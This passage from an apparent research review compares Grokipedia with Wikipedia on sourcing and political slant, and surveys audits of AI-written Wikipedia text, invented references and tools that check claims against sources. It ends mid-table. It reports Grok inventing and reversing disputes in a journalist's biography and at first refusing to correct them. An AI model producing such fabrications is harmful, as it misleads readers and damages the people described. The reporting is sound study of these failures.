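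The difference in academic sources matters most for weight, at least on subjects where scholars have done most of the serious work. In articles on history and society, academic sources made up 36% of citations in the average Wikipedia article and 14% in the average Grokipedia article. The pairs of articles whose mix of sources differed most included those on the Holocaust and the American Revolutionary War.

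These figures do not show that Grokipedia's articles are wrong. Mehdizadeh and colleagues warn that their categories are not a ranking. A census office, for example, is a better source for a city's population than most journals. The sorting was also imperfect. A second model's labels matched the first's on 82% of a test sample, and where they differed, two human coders chose the same label only 30% of the time. The boundary between news and opinion is especially uncertain, but the 17-point gap in academic sources is probably too large to come from sorting errors.

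Triedman and Mantzarlis counted 19 academic sites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited domains and only two among Wikipedia's. Their count seems to contradict the result from Mehdizadeh and colleagues, who classified the cited works rather than the websites. About 10% of the Wikipedia citations in the newer study linked to books on Google Books or the Internet Archive, and a count of domains doesn't identify a scholarly book cited that way as academic. It also misses Wikipedia citations that give a book's details without a link.

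The two encyclopedias also distribute their citations differently. Grokipedia had about 21 citations for every additional 1,000 words, almost regardless of subject, which Mehdizadeh and colleagues find consistent with a mechanical quota. Wikipedia averaged 34 per 1,000 words, but its citation density varied much more between articles. Some variation is desirable, since a disputed claim needs more support than a list of football results.

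By September 2026, 29 of the 1,000 Grokipedia articles cited Grokipedia itself, 269 times in all. None of the 69 articles that the researchers had also collected in November 2025 cited it then. Self-citation is a problem for any count of sources, because a view can seem to gain support whenever one entry repeats another.

### The politics of the cited news outlets

Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025), in *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, compared the political leanings of the news outlets cited in 17,790 pairs of articles, drawn from the 20,000 most-edited pages on English Wikipedia. They used a public dataset that scores outlets from left to right. For each pair, they subtracted the average score of Wikipedia's cited outlets from the average of Grokipedia's, so a positive result meant that Grokipedia's cited outlets were further to the right on average.

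The articles fell into two groups. Where Grokipedia's text stayed close to Wikipedia's, the sources showed little or no political shift, but where it differed sharply, they tended to move right. According to Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026), which announced the published version of the research, 66% of the articles were extensively rewritten. The rightward shift appeared in articles on religion, history, and literature and art. Overall, both encyclopedias still drew on left-leaning news.

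The politics of the outlets an encyclopedia article cites are only a rough guide to the article's own politics, because a left-leaning newspaper can report a fact neutrally and an editor can cite it for something nonpolitical, such as a football score. The measure also covers only news outlets, so it would miss a political shift in other sources. In the sample of Mehdizadeh and colleagues, journalism made up less than half of Wikipedia's citations and less than a third of Grokipedia's, and the shares of scholarship and think tanks differed greatly between the two.

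### How politicians come across

Vlahos and colleagues asked four models to rate the articles in both encyclopedias on 1,394 politicians who had served in government between 2016 and 2023. The scale ran from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to +2 (strongly biased in favour). The prompt's definition of neutrality followed Wikipedia's policy and included presenting significant views proportionally.

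| Judge | Wikipedia articles rated neutral | Grokipedia articles rated neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.7% | 15.2% |
| Grok-4 | 70.0% | 65.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 86.7% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 89.7% | 84.2% |

All four judges, including Grok, rated Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia. The average gap was nine points, far smaller than the disagreement between the judges. Claude rated about a third of the Wikipedia articles neutral and DeepSeek rated nine-tenths neutral, so the absolute figures mean little. The direction of the gap is more trustworthy because all four judges agreed on it.

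Vlahos and colleagues looked for a political pattern using experts' scores of the politicians' parties on nine issues. On Grokipedia, politicians whose parties were one standard deviation further to the economic right received ratings about 0.22 points more favourable. Wikipedia showed no significant economic slant. Politicians whose parties were more supportive of LGBT equality received slightly more favourable ratings on Wikipedia (0.08 points) and less favourable ones on Grokipedia (0.10 points). These effects are small on a five-point scale, though they could add up over thousands of biographies.

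Vlahos and colleagues attribute 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings to ideology, compared with 6% for Wikipedia. Their calculation also included large differences between the judges, so ideology's share is probably smaller in both cases.

The prompt included Wikipedia's definition of neutrality, which could have favoured Wikipedia. When the researchers removed it and repeated 800 ratings, 86% of the labels stayed the same, which suggests that the definition had little effect. A shared political lean among the judges is harder to rule out. Most leading models lean left of centre in published tests, and a left-leaning judge may detect praise of right-wing politicians more readily. Vlahos and colleagues argue that Grok's ratings of its own encyclopedia show that the bias is in the articles. This evidence would be stronger if Grok were known to lean right, but tests of its politics have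 given conflicting results. However, the same judges did detect Wikipedia's more favourable treatment of socially liberal politicians, so they did not miss all slant in that direction.

None of this measures due weight directly. Each judge read one article at a time, without the literature about the politician, so it had to rely on its training to decide whether a scandal deserved two sentences or ten. Nobody has compared these ratings with human ratings.

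### Is Wikipedia slanted, and has Grok corrected it?

The day after Grokipedia launched, Musk wrote that it would exceed Wikipedia "by several orders of magnitude in breadth, depth and accuracy" (Tuquero, 2025, *Musk’s AI-powered Grokipedia*). The argument behind this promise is that Wikipedia is politically slanted and that a machine can remove the slant by revising the text.

There is reasonable evidence for the first part. Vlahos and colleagues cite Greenstein and Zhu, who found that many Wikipedia articles on US politics were biased and that the direction and strength of the bias changed over time. They also cite a 2024 report by David Rozado, which found a mild to moderate tendency to associate right-of-centre public figures with more negative sentiment. Wikipedia's editors are disproportionately Western, white, young and male, which could affect what they consider important.

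Articles can differ in sentiment without breaching neutrality. If reliable sources criticise one politician more than another, Wikipedia's policy requires the articles to reflect that. This defence holds only if the sources themselves are fair, and Musk disputes that they are.

In principle, a machine could help with the second part. One system can apply the same instructions to every article, whereas the balance of a Wikipedia page depends partly on which volunteers take an interest in it. A supporter of Grokipedia could also welcome the results of Yasseri and Mohammadi, because if Wikipedia's news sources lean left and Grokipedia's lean left by less, the revision has moved towards the centre.

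But the movement was concentrated in a few subjects and came with fewer references per word. Triedman and Mantzarlis found a larger share of low-quality sources even by the independent scores. In the politicians' biographies, one slant seems to have partly replaced another, since Grokipedia's ratings followed economic ideology more closely than Wikipedia's did. Grokipedia's entry on media bias in the United States opens by defining the subject as an "empirically observed left-liberal slant" in mainstream news, whereas an encyclopedia that corrected for bias would attribute such a contested view to the people who hold it.

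The cause of these differences is unknown because xAI has not published Grok's instructions. Yasseri and Mohammadi suspect that Grokipedia's creators intended the shift, since it is strongest in particular contested subjects. The persona experiment shows that a short instruction could produce such a pattern, but so could a search tool that returns different pages for different topics.

Grokipedia may also be changing Wikipedia. Mehdizadeh and colleagues cite Leung and Strumpf, who studied 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies and found that human editing increased on pages with a Grokipedia counterpart, with larger increases where the two versions differed more. Competition may therefore draw editors' attention to disputed articles, but more editing doesn't show that those articles became more balanced.

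## Observation of live encyclopedias: audits and documented cases

Experiments test models under conditions that researchers choose, which may differ from how people use them on a live site. Wiki Education, whose programmes bring English Wikipedia about 19% of its new active editors, has done the most thorough check of published text. In 2025 its staff reviewed 178 articles that software had flagged as AI-written. More than two-thirds cited sources for information that those sources did not contain.

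### Wiki Education's review of 178 articles

Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (January 2026) reports that in the first half of 2025, staff noticed more and more student text with signs of chatbot use, such as bold words and bulleted lists in odd places. Other editors can easily fix formatting, so staff mainly wanted to find out whether the text was accurate. Sage Ross used Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, to check all 3,078 new articles that the organisation's programmes had produced since 2022. Pangram flagged 178 (5.8%), none of which dated from before the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. About half of the organisation's staff then spent a month reviewing the flagged articles.

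Staff expected to find invented references, but only 7% of the articles, or about twelve, had any. Far more often, a plausible sentence cited a real and relevant-looking source that did not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed verification, so the high failure rate does not come from counting long articles as failures because of one bad footnote. Staff could not tell whether the unsupported statements were true.

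The clean-up probably took far longer than the writing had. Staff moved recent work back to sandboxes, which are practice pages outside the encyclopedia itself. They proposed the worst articles for deletion and cut others to stubs of a few sentences, which can remove sound sentences along with unsupported ones. The audit did not measure that loss. Other editors cancelled several of the proposed deletions, even though Wiki Education had judged the content entirely hallucinated.

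The two-thirds figure covers only articles that Pangram flagged, so it leaves out any AI text that Pangram missed. Wiki Education did not review a matching set of unflagged articles in the same way, so the audit can't show how much worse the flagged ones were. New editors also misread sources without using a model, although a student who had read the sources seems unlikely to get nearly every sentence wrong. The writers were students and other newcomers, and experienced Wikipedians may check a chatbot's output more carefully.

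At least two-thirds of the 178 flagged articles, or about 120, contained unsupported claims. That is at least 4% or so of the new articles in these programmes since 2022. Up to a third of the flagged articles did not fail, so Wiki Education's conclusion that current chatbots cannot write accurate, verifiable text for Wikipedia is too strong. But an editor can identify those articles only by checking them, and Wiki Education found that checking took longer than researching and writing an article from scratch.

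### What changed after the audit

From autumn 2025, Wiki Education ran its participants' edits, including edits to drafts, through Pangram in near real time. Anyone whose text was flagged received an automatic email, and a new training module told participants never to paste a chatbot's output into Wikipedia. In the second half of 2025 the system raised 1,406 alerts, 314 of them for live articles. Only 5% of that autumn's participants triggered an alert in a live article, compared with the roughly 25% Wiki Education had expected from the earlier trend.

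In its update six months later, Wiki Education reported that the share of students' contributions flagged by Pangram had peaked in spring 2025 and then fallen to just above 10%. This is higher than the 5% of people who put flagged text into a live article because it covers all contributions, including the drafts and exercises where most of the flagged text appeared.

Wiki Education credits its guidance for the decline. The timing is consistent with this, but every participant received the guidance, so the only comparison is with an extrapolated trend. Some students may have moved to tools that disguise AI text, and Wiki Education acknowledges having no good way to count the AI text that Pangram misses.

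Wiki Education also moved the work of checking from the reviewer to the person who added the text. When Pangram flags text in a live article, staff remove it and ask the contributor to confirm every claim by quoting the passage that supports it. Text that passes can go back, whether or not a model wrote it. The rule applies Wikipedia's burden of proof quite literally. Many instructors came to share Wiki Education's view of chatbots after trying to verify work that their students swore they had written themselves.

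A contributor could still meet this demand with unbalanced text, such as the footbridge sentence about Pell. Meeting it also does not show what a rewrite has removed.

### How much of Wikipedia's new text is AI-written

The first well-known estimate is now mainly of historical interest. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) ran two detectors, GPTZero and Binoculars, on 2,909 English articles created in August 2024. They set each detector to flag about 1% of a sample of articles from before March 2022, when hardly anyone wrote with LLMs. GPTZero flagged 5.36% of the new articles, and subtracting the 1% expected false alarms gave the published estimate of 4.36%.

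Brooks and colleagues call this a lower bound because detectors miss some AI text. Bayer (2024) objects in *"As many as 5%" of new English Wikipedia articles* that the subtraction works only if the detectors wrongly flag human-written articles at the same rate in the old and new samples. The two samples were processed with different software, which can affect a detector's results, and the older articles had been through years of editing. The detectors also disagreed with each other. GPTZero flagged 156 English articles and Binoculars flagged 96, but only 45 articles were flagged by both.

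Brooks and colleagues also examined who wrote those 45 articles and why. Eight promoted a business, website or other organisation. One described a British estate and its supposedly notable former residents. A moderator found that nearly all its links were dead, that one was labelled "fictional", and that the house was for sale.

Another eight articles pushed a point of view. One user changed the outcome of an Albanian conflict from "Mixed Results" to "Victory" in an existing article, deleted the supporting text, and an hour later created a new AI-written article on the same conflict. Two other articles were supposedly about subjects such as a type of weapon but dealt mostly with particular politicians. In these cases the users seem to have intended the undue weight, and the model made it easy to produce.

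Ellia Lebleu, a co-founder of WikiProject AI Cleanup, gave more recent figures in an October 2026 interview with IEEE Spectrum, which Le Fil IA's *Comment les éditeurs de Wikipédia font en sorte que l'encyclopédie reste rédigée* (2026) summarises in French. The project's volunteers have looked for problematic AI text on Wikipedia since 2023. The AI-text detector Pangram flagged about 20% of new articles and drafts in late 2025 and 15% to 16% in early 2026. Lebleu considers these figures very cautious minimums because the tool produced no false alarms on text from before ChatGPT.

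The reason for the fall is unclear. New rules may have discouraged people, or newer models may produce text that Pangram can't yet detect. The fall also complicates Wiki Education's explanation of its own results, since flagged text became less common across English Wikipedia too, where most editors never received the organisation's emails. However, the two falls don't cover exactly the same months, and Wiki Education's seems to have been larger.

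| Estimate | Material | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks and colleagues | New English articles | August 2024 | 4.36% |
| Lebleu, using Pangram | New English articles and drafts | Late 2025 | about 20% |
| Lebleu, using Pangram | New English articles and drafts | Early 2026 | 15–16% |
| Wiki Education, using Pangram | Students' contributions, including drafts | After guidance began | just above 10% |

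These four figures don't form a trend, because the detectors and the material differ. The inclusion of drafts is probably the most important difference, since many drafts never become articles and readers seldom see them. All four concern new contributions, whereas most of English Wikipedia's articles are older than ChatGPT. Huang and colleagues estimated the influence of LLMs on existing articles at about 1% in certain categories.

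The share is much higher on the wider web. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports an analysis by the company Graphite of 55,400 English-language pages published between January 2020 and March 2026, which found that about half of new articles since early 2025 have been mainly AI-written. Software again made the classifications, but the gap suggests that Wikipedia has so far taken in less AI text than the wider web.

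Counting the warnings that editors place on articles gives a poor estimate of how much AI-generated text there is. In *Contextuality and Contradictions*, Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) collected every use of English Wikipedia's "AI-generated" banner from October 2024 to September 2026 and found 11,882 banners on 11,780 pages. Editors placed 2,717 of them in the first fourteen months and 9,165 in the next ten, when the share of text that Pangram flagged was falling. Three editors placed about 70% of the banners, so the count depends heavily on how much time a few people spend tagging. Morgenstern and colleagues did not judge whether the tags were right.

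### The Open Knowledge Association's translations

To find out what goes wrong inside an article, someone has to compare its text with its sources, because these figures don't show it. Individual cases found this way can prove that a failure happens and often show how, but they can't show how often, because people write about the errors they find and rarely about the articles that turned out to be fine.

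The Open Knowledge Association, a non-profit, pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with LLMs. After editors noticed errors in its translations, Lebleu checked the first few on a list instead of choosing suspicious ones, and found errors there too. According to 404 Media, some translations swapped sources or added unsourced sentences. The translation of an article on the 1879 French Senate election included new paragraphs that cited unrelated material. In these cases, as with the false page reference for the La Bourdonnaye family, the translation tool changed or added content instead of only translating it.

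A swapped source is especially hard to notice because the sentence may be translated accurately but cite a different work from the original article. A bilingual reviewer who compared only the prose would approve it. Editors also complained of missing links, broken formatting and translators whose English was too weak to spot the problems.

Working conditions may have contributed. A job advertisement from the association offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week and expected five to 20 articles a week, depending on their size. That leaves two to eight hours per article, including any source checking. Jonathan Zimmermann, the association's founder, told 404 Media that translators are paid by the hour and have no fixed quota, and that some of the worst cases came from people who worked unusually fast out of enthusiasm. He accepts that errors "absolutely do occur".

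The editors chose not to ban the project. If a translator receives four justified warnings within six months for content that fails verification, the next failure leads to a block without further warning. Editors may then delete whatever that person added, unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for it. This spares reviewers from checking every footnote in dozens of long articles, but a careful translation by the same person could also be deleted.

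Zimmermann's main remedy is a second model that compares each finished draft with the original and reports discrepancies and omissions. Zimmermann says early findings suggest it is "highly effective", though there are no published figures. Such a comparison should be good at catching added paragraphs and swapped footnotes. It would not catch an unsupported claim that was already in the original, because a faithful translation would repeat it.

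### Machine translation in smaller editions

Wikipedia has editions in hundreds of languages, and many have few editors to check machine translations. In January 2019, Google Translate became part of the translation tool that Wikipedia offers its editors. Bayer summarises a study of more than a hundred languages, which found that the change increased the production of translated content by 149%. Existing editors produced more and new ones joined. The study also found that biographies and geographical articles reached languages that had lacked them.

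The study measured how much people translated but did not measure accuracy. Anyone who relies on these editions needs both figures, because more articles leave the same small group of volunteers with more footnotes to check. Brooks and colleagues note that the Swedish and Cebuano editions contain millions of automatically generated pages (Cebuano is a language of the Philippines). They also warn that an AI-written article in one language can spread to others through translation. If editors later delete the original from English Wikipedia, the copies remain until somebody in each edition deals with them.

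Detectors are less useful outside English. Brooks and colleagues found lower shares of AI text in German, French and Italian than in English, but their tools were built mainly for English, and Binoculars is known to miss more AI text in other languages. Detectors may also flag articles that have an innocent explanation. Binoculars flagged 57 articles that one prolific contributor to Italian Wikipedia had openly translated from French, while GPTZero flagged none of them. These tests covered only large European languages, so they give no estimate for small editions, where the risk is probably greatest.

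Clean-up work is also uneven. 林 (2026), in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, reports that Chinese Wikipedia's page for an AI clean-up project dates from 29 September 2026 and was still a placeholder in late October. If volunteers in such a widely spoken language are only starting to organise, editions with a handful of regular editors seem unlikely to be further ahead.

### Real papers on the wrong subject

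Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup describes a case in the article on the beetle *Estola albosignata*, where AI-written paragraphs cited a German paper and a French one. Both papers existed, but neither was relevant, and the French one was about a genus of crabs. An English-speaking reviewer who checked only that the papers existed would have let the paragraphs stand.

The project contrasts this with "Leninist historiography", an article that a model had written in full. It cited Russian and Hungarian works for which Google found no results. A catalogue search exposes references like these fairly quickly, whereas checking the beetle article required reading foreign-language zoology. The project also tells editors to check sources before removing AI text, so that they don't delete legitimate sources with it.

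*Why is "Trypsin-sensitive photosynthetic activities in chloroplast membranes" cited* (Polygnotus, 2026) gives examples of citations unrelated to the articles they appear in. Wikipedia's list of the tallest buildings in Chicago cited the chloroplast paper named in the title. An article about a fish cited a 1975 paper on the sedative lorazepam and sexual disorders, and a list of Disney television films cited a study of rat livers.

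The likely cause is the PMID, an identification number that PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, gives each paper. Wikipedia's references often include it. Polygnotus argues that models have learned that a proper article contains PMIDs without learning what they are for. The rat-liver study has PMID 9, and a study of a cattle disease that also turned up has PMID 100. These numbers look like placeholders that a model filled in for the sake of form. Because PubMed numbers its papers in sequence, nearly any small number leads to a real one. The link works, so a program that checks for dead links would not flag it.

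These cases fit the pattern in Wiki Education's audit. In the interview, Lebleu said that completely invented references have become rarer since models gained retrieval, but that models often misstate their sources and that citations which don't support the text are extremely common. Retrieval has therefore reduced the errors that were easiest to catch, but finding the remaining ones requires reading the cited sources.

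### Biographies on Grokipedia

People who read an article about themselves can spot errors that no outsider would suspect. Richard Evans, a British historian of Nazi Germany, looked up his own entry soon after Grokipedia launched. It named the wrong doctoral supervisor and the wrong predecessor in his Cambridge professorship, and it wrongly credited him with supervising theses on Bismarck's social policy. These errors would look plausible to a stranger because they concern ordinary details of an academic career.

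Evans also examined Grokipedia's entry on Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and war minister. According to the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), he found that it repeated falsehoods Speer had spread about himself, which an award-winning biography had corrected in 2017. Evans attributed this to Grokipedia giving chatroom comments the same status as serious scholarship. An older falsehood has had more time to spread online than its correction, so a system that favors frequently repeated claims could easily reproduce the falsehood.

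The most detailed account is *Grokipedia's Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)* by Charlie Savage, a reporter at *The New York Times*. Savage found the basic biography in his Grokipedia entry accurate and in places fuller than Wikipedia's. The errors were concentrated in the passages about controversy and political bias.

| What the entry stated | What Savage found |
|---|---|
| A *National Review* writer accused Savage of quoting selectively from a plea agreement in an article of 30 July 2020 | Neither article exists, and the plea agreement dates from 19 August. Savage had in fact criticised the writer's work, and the writer conceded the main error. |
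| The *Washington Examiner* demanded that Savage retract reporting on the Durham investigation | Savage had demanded corrections from the *Examiner*. |
| A law professor's review showed that Savage's book on the Obama administration was politically biased | The review regretted that the book had little about military lawyers and did not accuse Savage of favouring Obama. |
| Savage's coverage of the Durham investigation drew accusations of harsher treatment | Neither of the two cited sources makes the accusation. |

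The first two rows each describe a real dispute between real people but reverse their roles. A reader who searched for the names would find that the dispute had happened and might take that as confirmation. The footnote for the first dispute led to the *National Review* writer's reply, in which he admitted his mistake.

Savage is not a neutral source, but anyone can check the dates and footnotes. The third row is the least clear-cut, because the same review called the book "essentially a polemic". That provides some basis for reporting criticism, though not the criticism Grok described.

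Savage suspects that Grok has instructions to include conservative criticism and invents some when it finds too little. The uncontroversial parts of the entry were accurate, which is consistent with this suspicion, but one entry isn't enough to distinguish it from another explanation. A model that has written a heading such as "Controversies and Criticism" will tend to fill the section, which could have a similar effect without any political instruction.

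*Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (Savage, 2026) describes how the correction took several attempts. A Wikipedia editor under the pseudonym Virginia Belmont asked Grok to read Savage's post and correct the entry. Grok refused on the grounds that the request was too vague and that the post was self-published by someone with a motive to counter criticism. Belmont then challenged only the claim about the plea agreement and added a Justice Department press release that showed the agreement's date. Grok deleted the claim and this time accepted the same post as reliable supporting evidence.

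Grok's first answer would be sensible if somebody were trying to remove true criticism, but an independent source is unlikely to state that an invented article was never written. Savage succeeded on this point only because the false story contained an impossible date. On Wikipedia, whoever wanted to keep the claim would have had to prove it, and an editor could have removed it after showing that the footnote did not support it. Savage then got Grok to fix or delete most of the other errors, but only people who discover that they have an entry and have time to dispute it can do this.

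### PolitiFact's review of Grokipedia's additions

Two weeks after Grokipedia launched, the fact-checking site PolitiFact compared some of its entries with the Wikipedia articles they came from. Musk had said in a podcast that Grok's task was to go through Wikipedia's top million articles and "add, modify and delete". PolitiFact's Tuquero reported that many entries were almost identical to Wikipedia's and that problems appeared where they differed.

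Grokipedia's entry on the Canadian singer Feist was mostly a copy, but it added that her father had died in May 2021. The citation led to a 2017 ranking of Canadian indie rock songs. The date may be correct, but an article from 2017 can't support it. The entry on "culminating point", a term in military theory, cited the wrong chapter of the book that introduced the idea. Several references in the entry on Adele's song "Hello" were Instagram videos with unattributed commentary.

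The text of the entry on "Monday" was a 96% match for Wikipedia's, but Wikipedia's 22 references were gone and only a general credit to Wikipedia remained. A claim-by-claim audit would give the two versions nearly the same score, but the copy no longer has the citations readers would need to check individual statements.

PolitiFact then corrected its own article, which had wrongly said that Grokipedia misstated the order in which the Nobel Prizes are presented. The other examples remain valid, but the mistake shows why a list of errors needs checking as carefully as the entries do. PolitiFact also chose which entries to review and did not publish a rate, so its findings don't show how many of Grokipedia's entries had such problems.

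### Invented references outside encyclopedias

Similar errors have reached official documents. In May 2025, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, released a report for the "Make America Healthy Again" campaign that cited sources that did not exist. Tuquero treats the faulty citations as an example of the same AI-related problem. A government health report carries more authority than a student's Wikipedia article, and other writers may cite it without checking its references.

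A count over a very large sample exists for scientific papers but not yet for encyclopedias. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three collections of preprints (papers that researchers post before formal publication) and from PubMed Central, which holds published articles in medicine and biology.

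Zhao and colleagues searched for each title in two large databases. For titles without a match, they used a small model to set aside non-academic sources and repair badly extracted titles, then searched again, ending with Google Scholar. Some genuine references fail such a test because of odd formatting or obscure publishers, so they measured the failure rate before LLMs came into use and counted only the rise above it. The method can't prove that any single reference is invented, but it avoids attributing to LLMs errors that people were already making.

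| Collection | Main subjects | Estimated share of references that were invented, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% |
| PubMed Central | Medicine and biology | 0.27% |
| arXiv | Mathematics, physics and computing | 0.39% |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law and humanities | 1.91% |

In total, Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references in 2025. This assumes that the trend up to August continued for the rest of the year, and the figure for PubMed Central is scaled up from a 10% sample. Most of the increase came from papers that mixed one or two invented references with many real ones, which makes the invented ones harder to notice. A few careless authors with wholly fabricated bibliographies account for little of it.

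Expert review did not remove many of the invented references. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. Moderators at arXiv rejected papers with invented references more often than other papers, but an estimated 78.8% of the invented references still got through. Wikipedia's volunteers have less time per article than a journal's reviewers and usually know less about its subject, so they are unlikely to do better by reading alone.

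The invented references also tended to name well-known researchers. When the author names belonged to real people, those people had published 68.8% more than authors named in comparable genuine references. The real references in the same papers tended to name prominent authors too, although the evidence for this is weaker. An encyclopedia article whose sources came from a model could therefore over-represent prominent researchers even if every source existed.

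The percentages aren't directly comparable with Wiki Education's 7%, which is a share of articles and covers only those that a detector had flagged. Zhao and colleagues counted only titles that don't exist. They did not check whether real papers supported the sentences that cited them, so the German and French papers in the beetle article would have passed their test.

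## Tests of tools that check a claim against its source

A program can usually detect a fabricated reference by searching a catalogue or database, but someone has to read a source to find out whether it supports the text. Claim-source checkers use a language model to do that reading. The best-documented one for Wikipedia catches about 70% of the citations that do not support their text, but most of its warnings are false alarms.

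### Does the cited work exist?

Most recent publications have an identifier, such as an ISBN, a web address or a DOI (a permanent code for a paper or dataset). A program can look up a DOI and compare the registered title, authors and year with those in the footnote. It can test an ISBN before looking it up, because the last digit of a 13-digit ISBN depends on the other twelve. Random digits pass this test about one time in ten.

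Comparing titles and authors matters most, because a working code may belong to a different publication. *CiteCheck* (2026) automates this comparison. The system retrieves candidate publications from scholarly databases, uses an LLM to compare them with the citation, and labels the citation an exact match, a minor error or a major error. It was tested on 982 physics citations, some with deliberate errors that ranged from slightly wrong details to complete inventions. CiteCheck labelled 88.9% correctly and did better than GPT, Claude and Gemini models, including versions with web search.

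That figure does not show how many genuine references CiteCheck rejected. Physics is probably also a favourable subject, since databases cover its journals well. A Wikipedia article about a village may cite a parish history that no database lists, so a failed search alone is weak evidence of fabrication. Non-existent references count as a sign of AI under English Wikipedia's rule for quickly deleting machine-written pages, but, as 林 reports, reviewers must first rule out typing errors and dead links.

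### How a checker reaches a verdict

Checking whether a source supports a sentence takes five steps:

1. Isolate the claim that the footnote should support.
2. Fetch the cited source.
3. Find the passage that bears on the claim.
4. Judge whether the passage supports the claim fully, partly or not at all.
5. Show the passage to a person, who decides what to do.

*Exploration of automated verifiability checks* has the most detailed figures on the early steps. It is on Wikimedia Phabricator, the site where Wikipedia's developers discuss their work. A researcher at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took 300 edits from December 2025 that were tagged as adding a reference and tried to collect a claim and a readable source from each.

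| Stage | Edits left | What went wrong with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Open the edit | 292 | 8 no longer existed |
| Find a claim and a web address | 251 | 20 had no web address (some cited books), 13 had no new citation, 8 had no clear claim |
| Load the web page | 192 | 46 blocked the program or were missing, 13 never responded |

Some of the 192 pages were still unusable because a paywall hid the text or the link led only to an abstract. The researcher estimates that almost half of new citations would get no verdict, though these counts suggest about 40%. That share may well grow as more websites block automated visitors. Archived copies help, but a contributor to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Identify cases where reference does not support published claim* had heard that some sites now block the Internet Archive too.

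A checker catches fewer unsupported claims when it can't access all of an article's sources. If it catches 80% of the unsupported claims whose sources it can access, but can access only 60% of the sources, it will catch about 48% of the unsupported claims in the whole article. The sources it can't access include printed books and paywalled journals, which are often the best ones.

Isolating the claim that a footnote supports is difficult. The Foundation's researcher used the whole sentence around the footnote, while a volunteer's tool used the text between that footnote and the previous one. Suppose a sentence gives a singer's birthplace, first album and latest prize, with a footnote after each. The whole-sentence method will fault every source for lacking two of the three facts, and the between-footnotes method may separate a fact from the singer's name. The volunteer tools also can't combine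 several sources that each support part of a claim. Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) note in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* that editors often use one footnote at the start or end of a paragraph to cover all of it, which further complicates the task.

A single sentence usually makes several claims. The Foundation's researcher counted an average of 4.5 per sentence in the first fifty examined. One sentence about the band Soundgarden made four: the band signed with A&M Records, it did so in 1989, A&M was a major label, and Soundgarden was among the first grunge bands to sign with one. Many editors would accept a source that gave the date and showed that the signing was unusual. A model that required the source to support all four claims would reject it.

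The evidence for a claim may also be scattered through the source. Walden and colleagues tested how well search programs find such evidence, using claims from 264 Wikipedia biographies. The best program did well when one sentence was enough, but its success fell by at least 12 percentage points for each further sentence the claim needed. When a claim in the body of an article needed several sentences of evidence, those sentences were almost nine sentences apart on average. A checker can avoid the search by giving the model the whole source, but the volunteer's tool cut sources off after 12,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 words.

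To test the judgement itself, the Foundation's researcher gave 37 claims with readable sources to gpt-oss-20B, a fairly small open model. It identified unsupported claims well but was too strict with supported ones, and its verdicts differed from the researcher's on five of them. Two of these depended on a date that was missing from the extracted text. In another, the model required evidence that the singer Sabrina Carpenter is American. The fourth concerned the name of a fictional character's father, and the fifth concerned whether a few examples justify the word "many".

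People find such cases difficult too. One Wikipedia sentence stated that future missions may use fungus-based paint to protect spacecraft from radiation. Its source discussed these paints and space travel but not future missions, and the researcher chose "unsupported" over "partly supported". Walden and two colleagues judged 160 claims, with two people judging each, and their agreement was 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement this low makes a model's score against human verdicts hard to interpret.

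### Tools for Wikipedia editors

Petroni and colleagues presented an early system, SIDE, in *Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI* (2023). SIDE learned from existing Wikipedia citations to estimate how well a web page supports a claim, and it searched for better pages where the support seemed weak. Among the 10% of citations that SIDE rated weakest, people preferred its suggested replacement 70% of the time.

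That result shows that SIDE could often improve a weak citation, but not how many bad ones it missed. Replacing the source instead of deleting the sentence keeps a true claim in the article. The risk is that a program searching the web for a page that agrees with a sentence will often find one, whether or not the page is reliable.

Volunteers have built smaller tools that run in an editor's browser. In *Source Verification AI Assistant*, Phlsph7 (2023) offered an experimental script that searched a source for supporting sentences and quoted them. Lebleu said in the October 2026 interview that a fellow volunteer had made an AI tool for checking sources and that it still made mistakes. The description fits AI Source Verification, which the editor Alaexis developed from a script by Polygnotus, who traced the strange PubMed citations.

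When an editor using this tool clicks a footnote, the tool fetches the cited page and sends it with the claim to a model. The editor can choose Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or a free open model. The model returns "supported", "partially supported" or "not supported", with an explanation. If the source is a book or behind a paywall, the editor can paste in the text. Alaexis reported in *AI Source Verification* in March 2026 that the tool catches about 70% of citations that don't support their claims and wrongly flags fewer than 15% of those that do.

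These figures are useful but rough, because the collection Alaexis described had only about 100 checks. If 20 of them involved bad citations, each one would change the catch rate by five points. Claude performed best in Alaexis's comparison of models. Alaexis said in one account that the open models were only slightly worse, but the tool's own page describes the commercial models as significantly better than the free option. More recent models may well judge more accurately, but they still won't be able to check claims against blocked pages and missing books.

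### Why most warnings can be wrong

Suppose an article has 100 cited claims, 20 of them unsupported by their sources. A checker that flags 80% of the unsupported claims and 10% of the supported ones would catch 16 unsupported claims and miss four. It would also flag eight supported claims, so a third of its 24 flags would be wrong.

The proportion depends heavily on how common unsupported claims are. If u is the share of claims that are unsupported, c the catch rate and f the share of sound claims that the checker flags, then:

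> share of flags that are wrong = f(1 − u) / [f(1 − u) + cu]

The next table applies the same checker to 1,000 claims from four kinds of text.

| Unsupported claims | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 720 | 180 | 10 | 1% |
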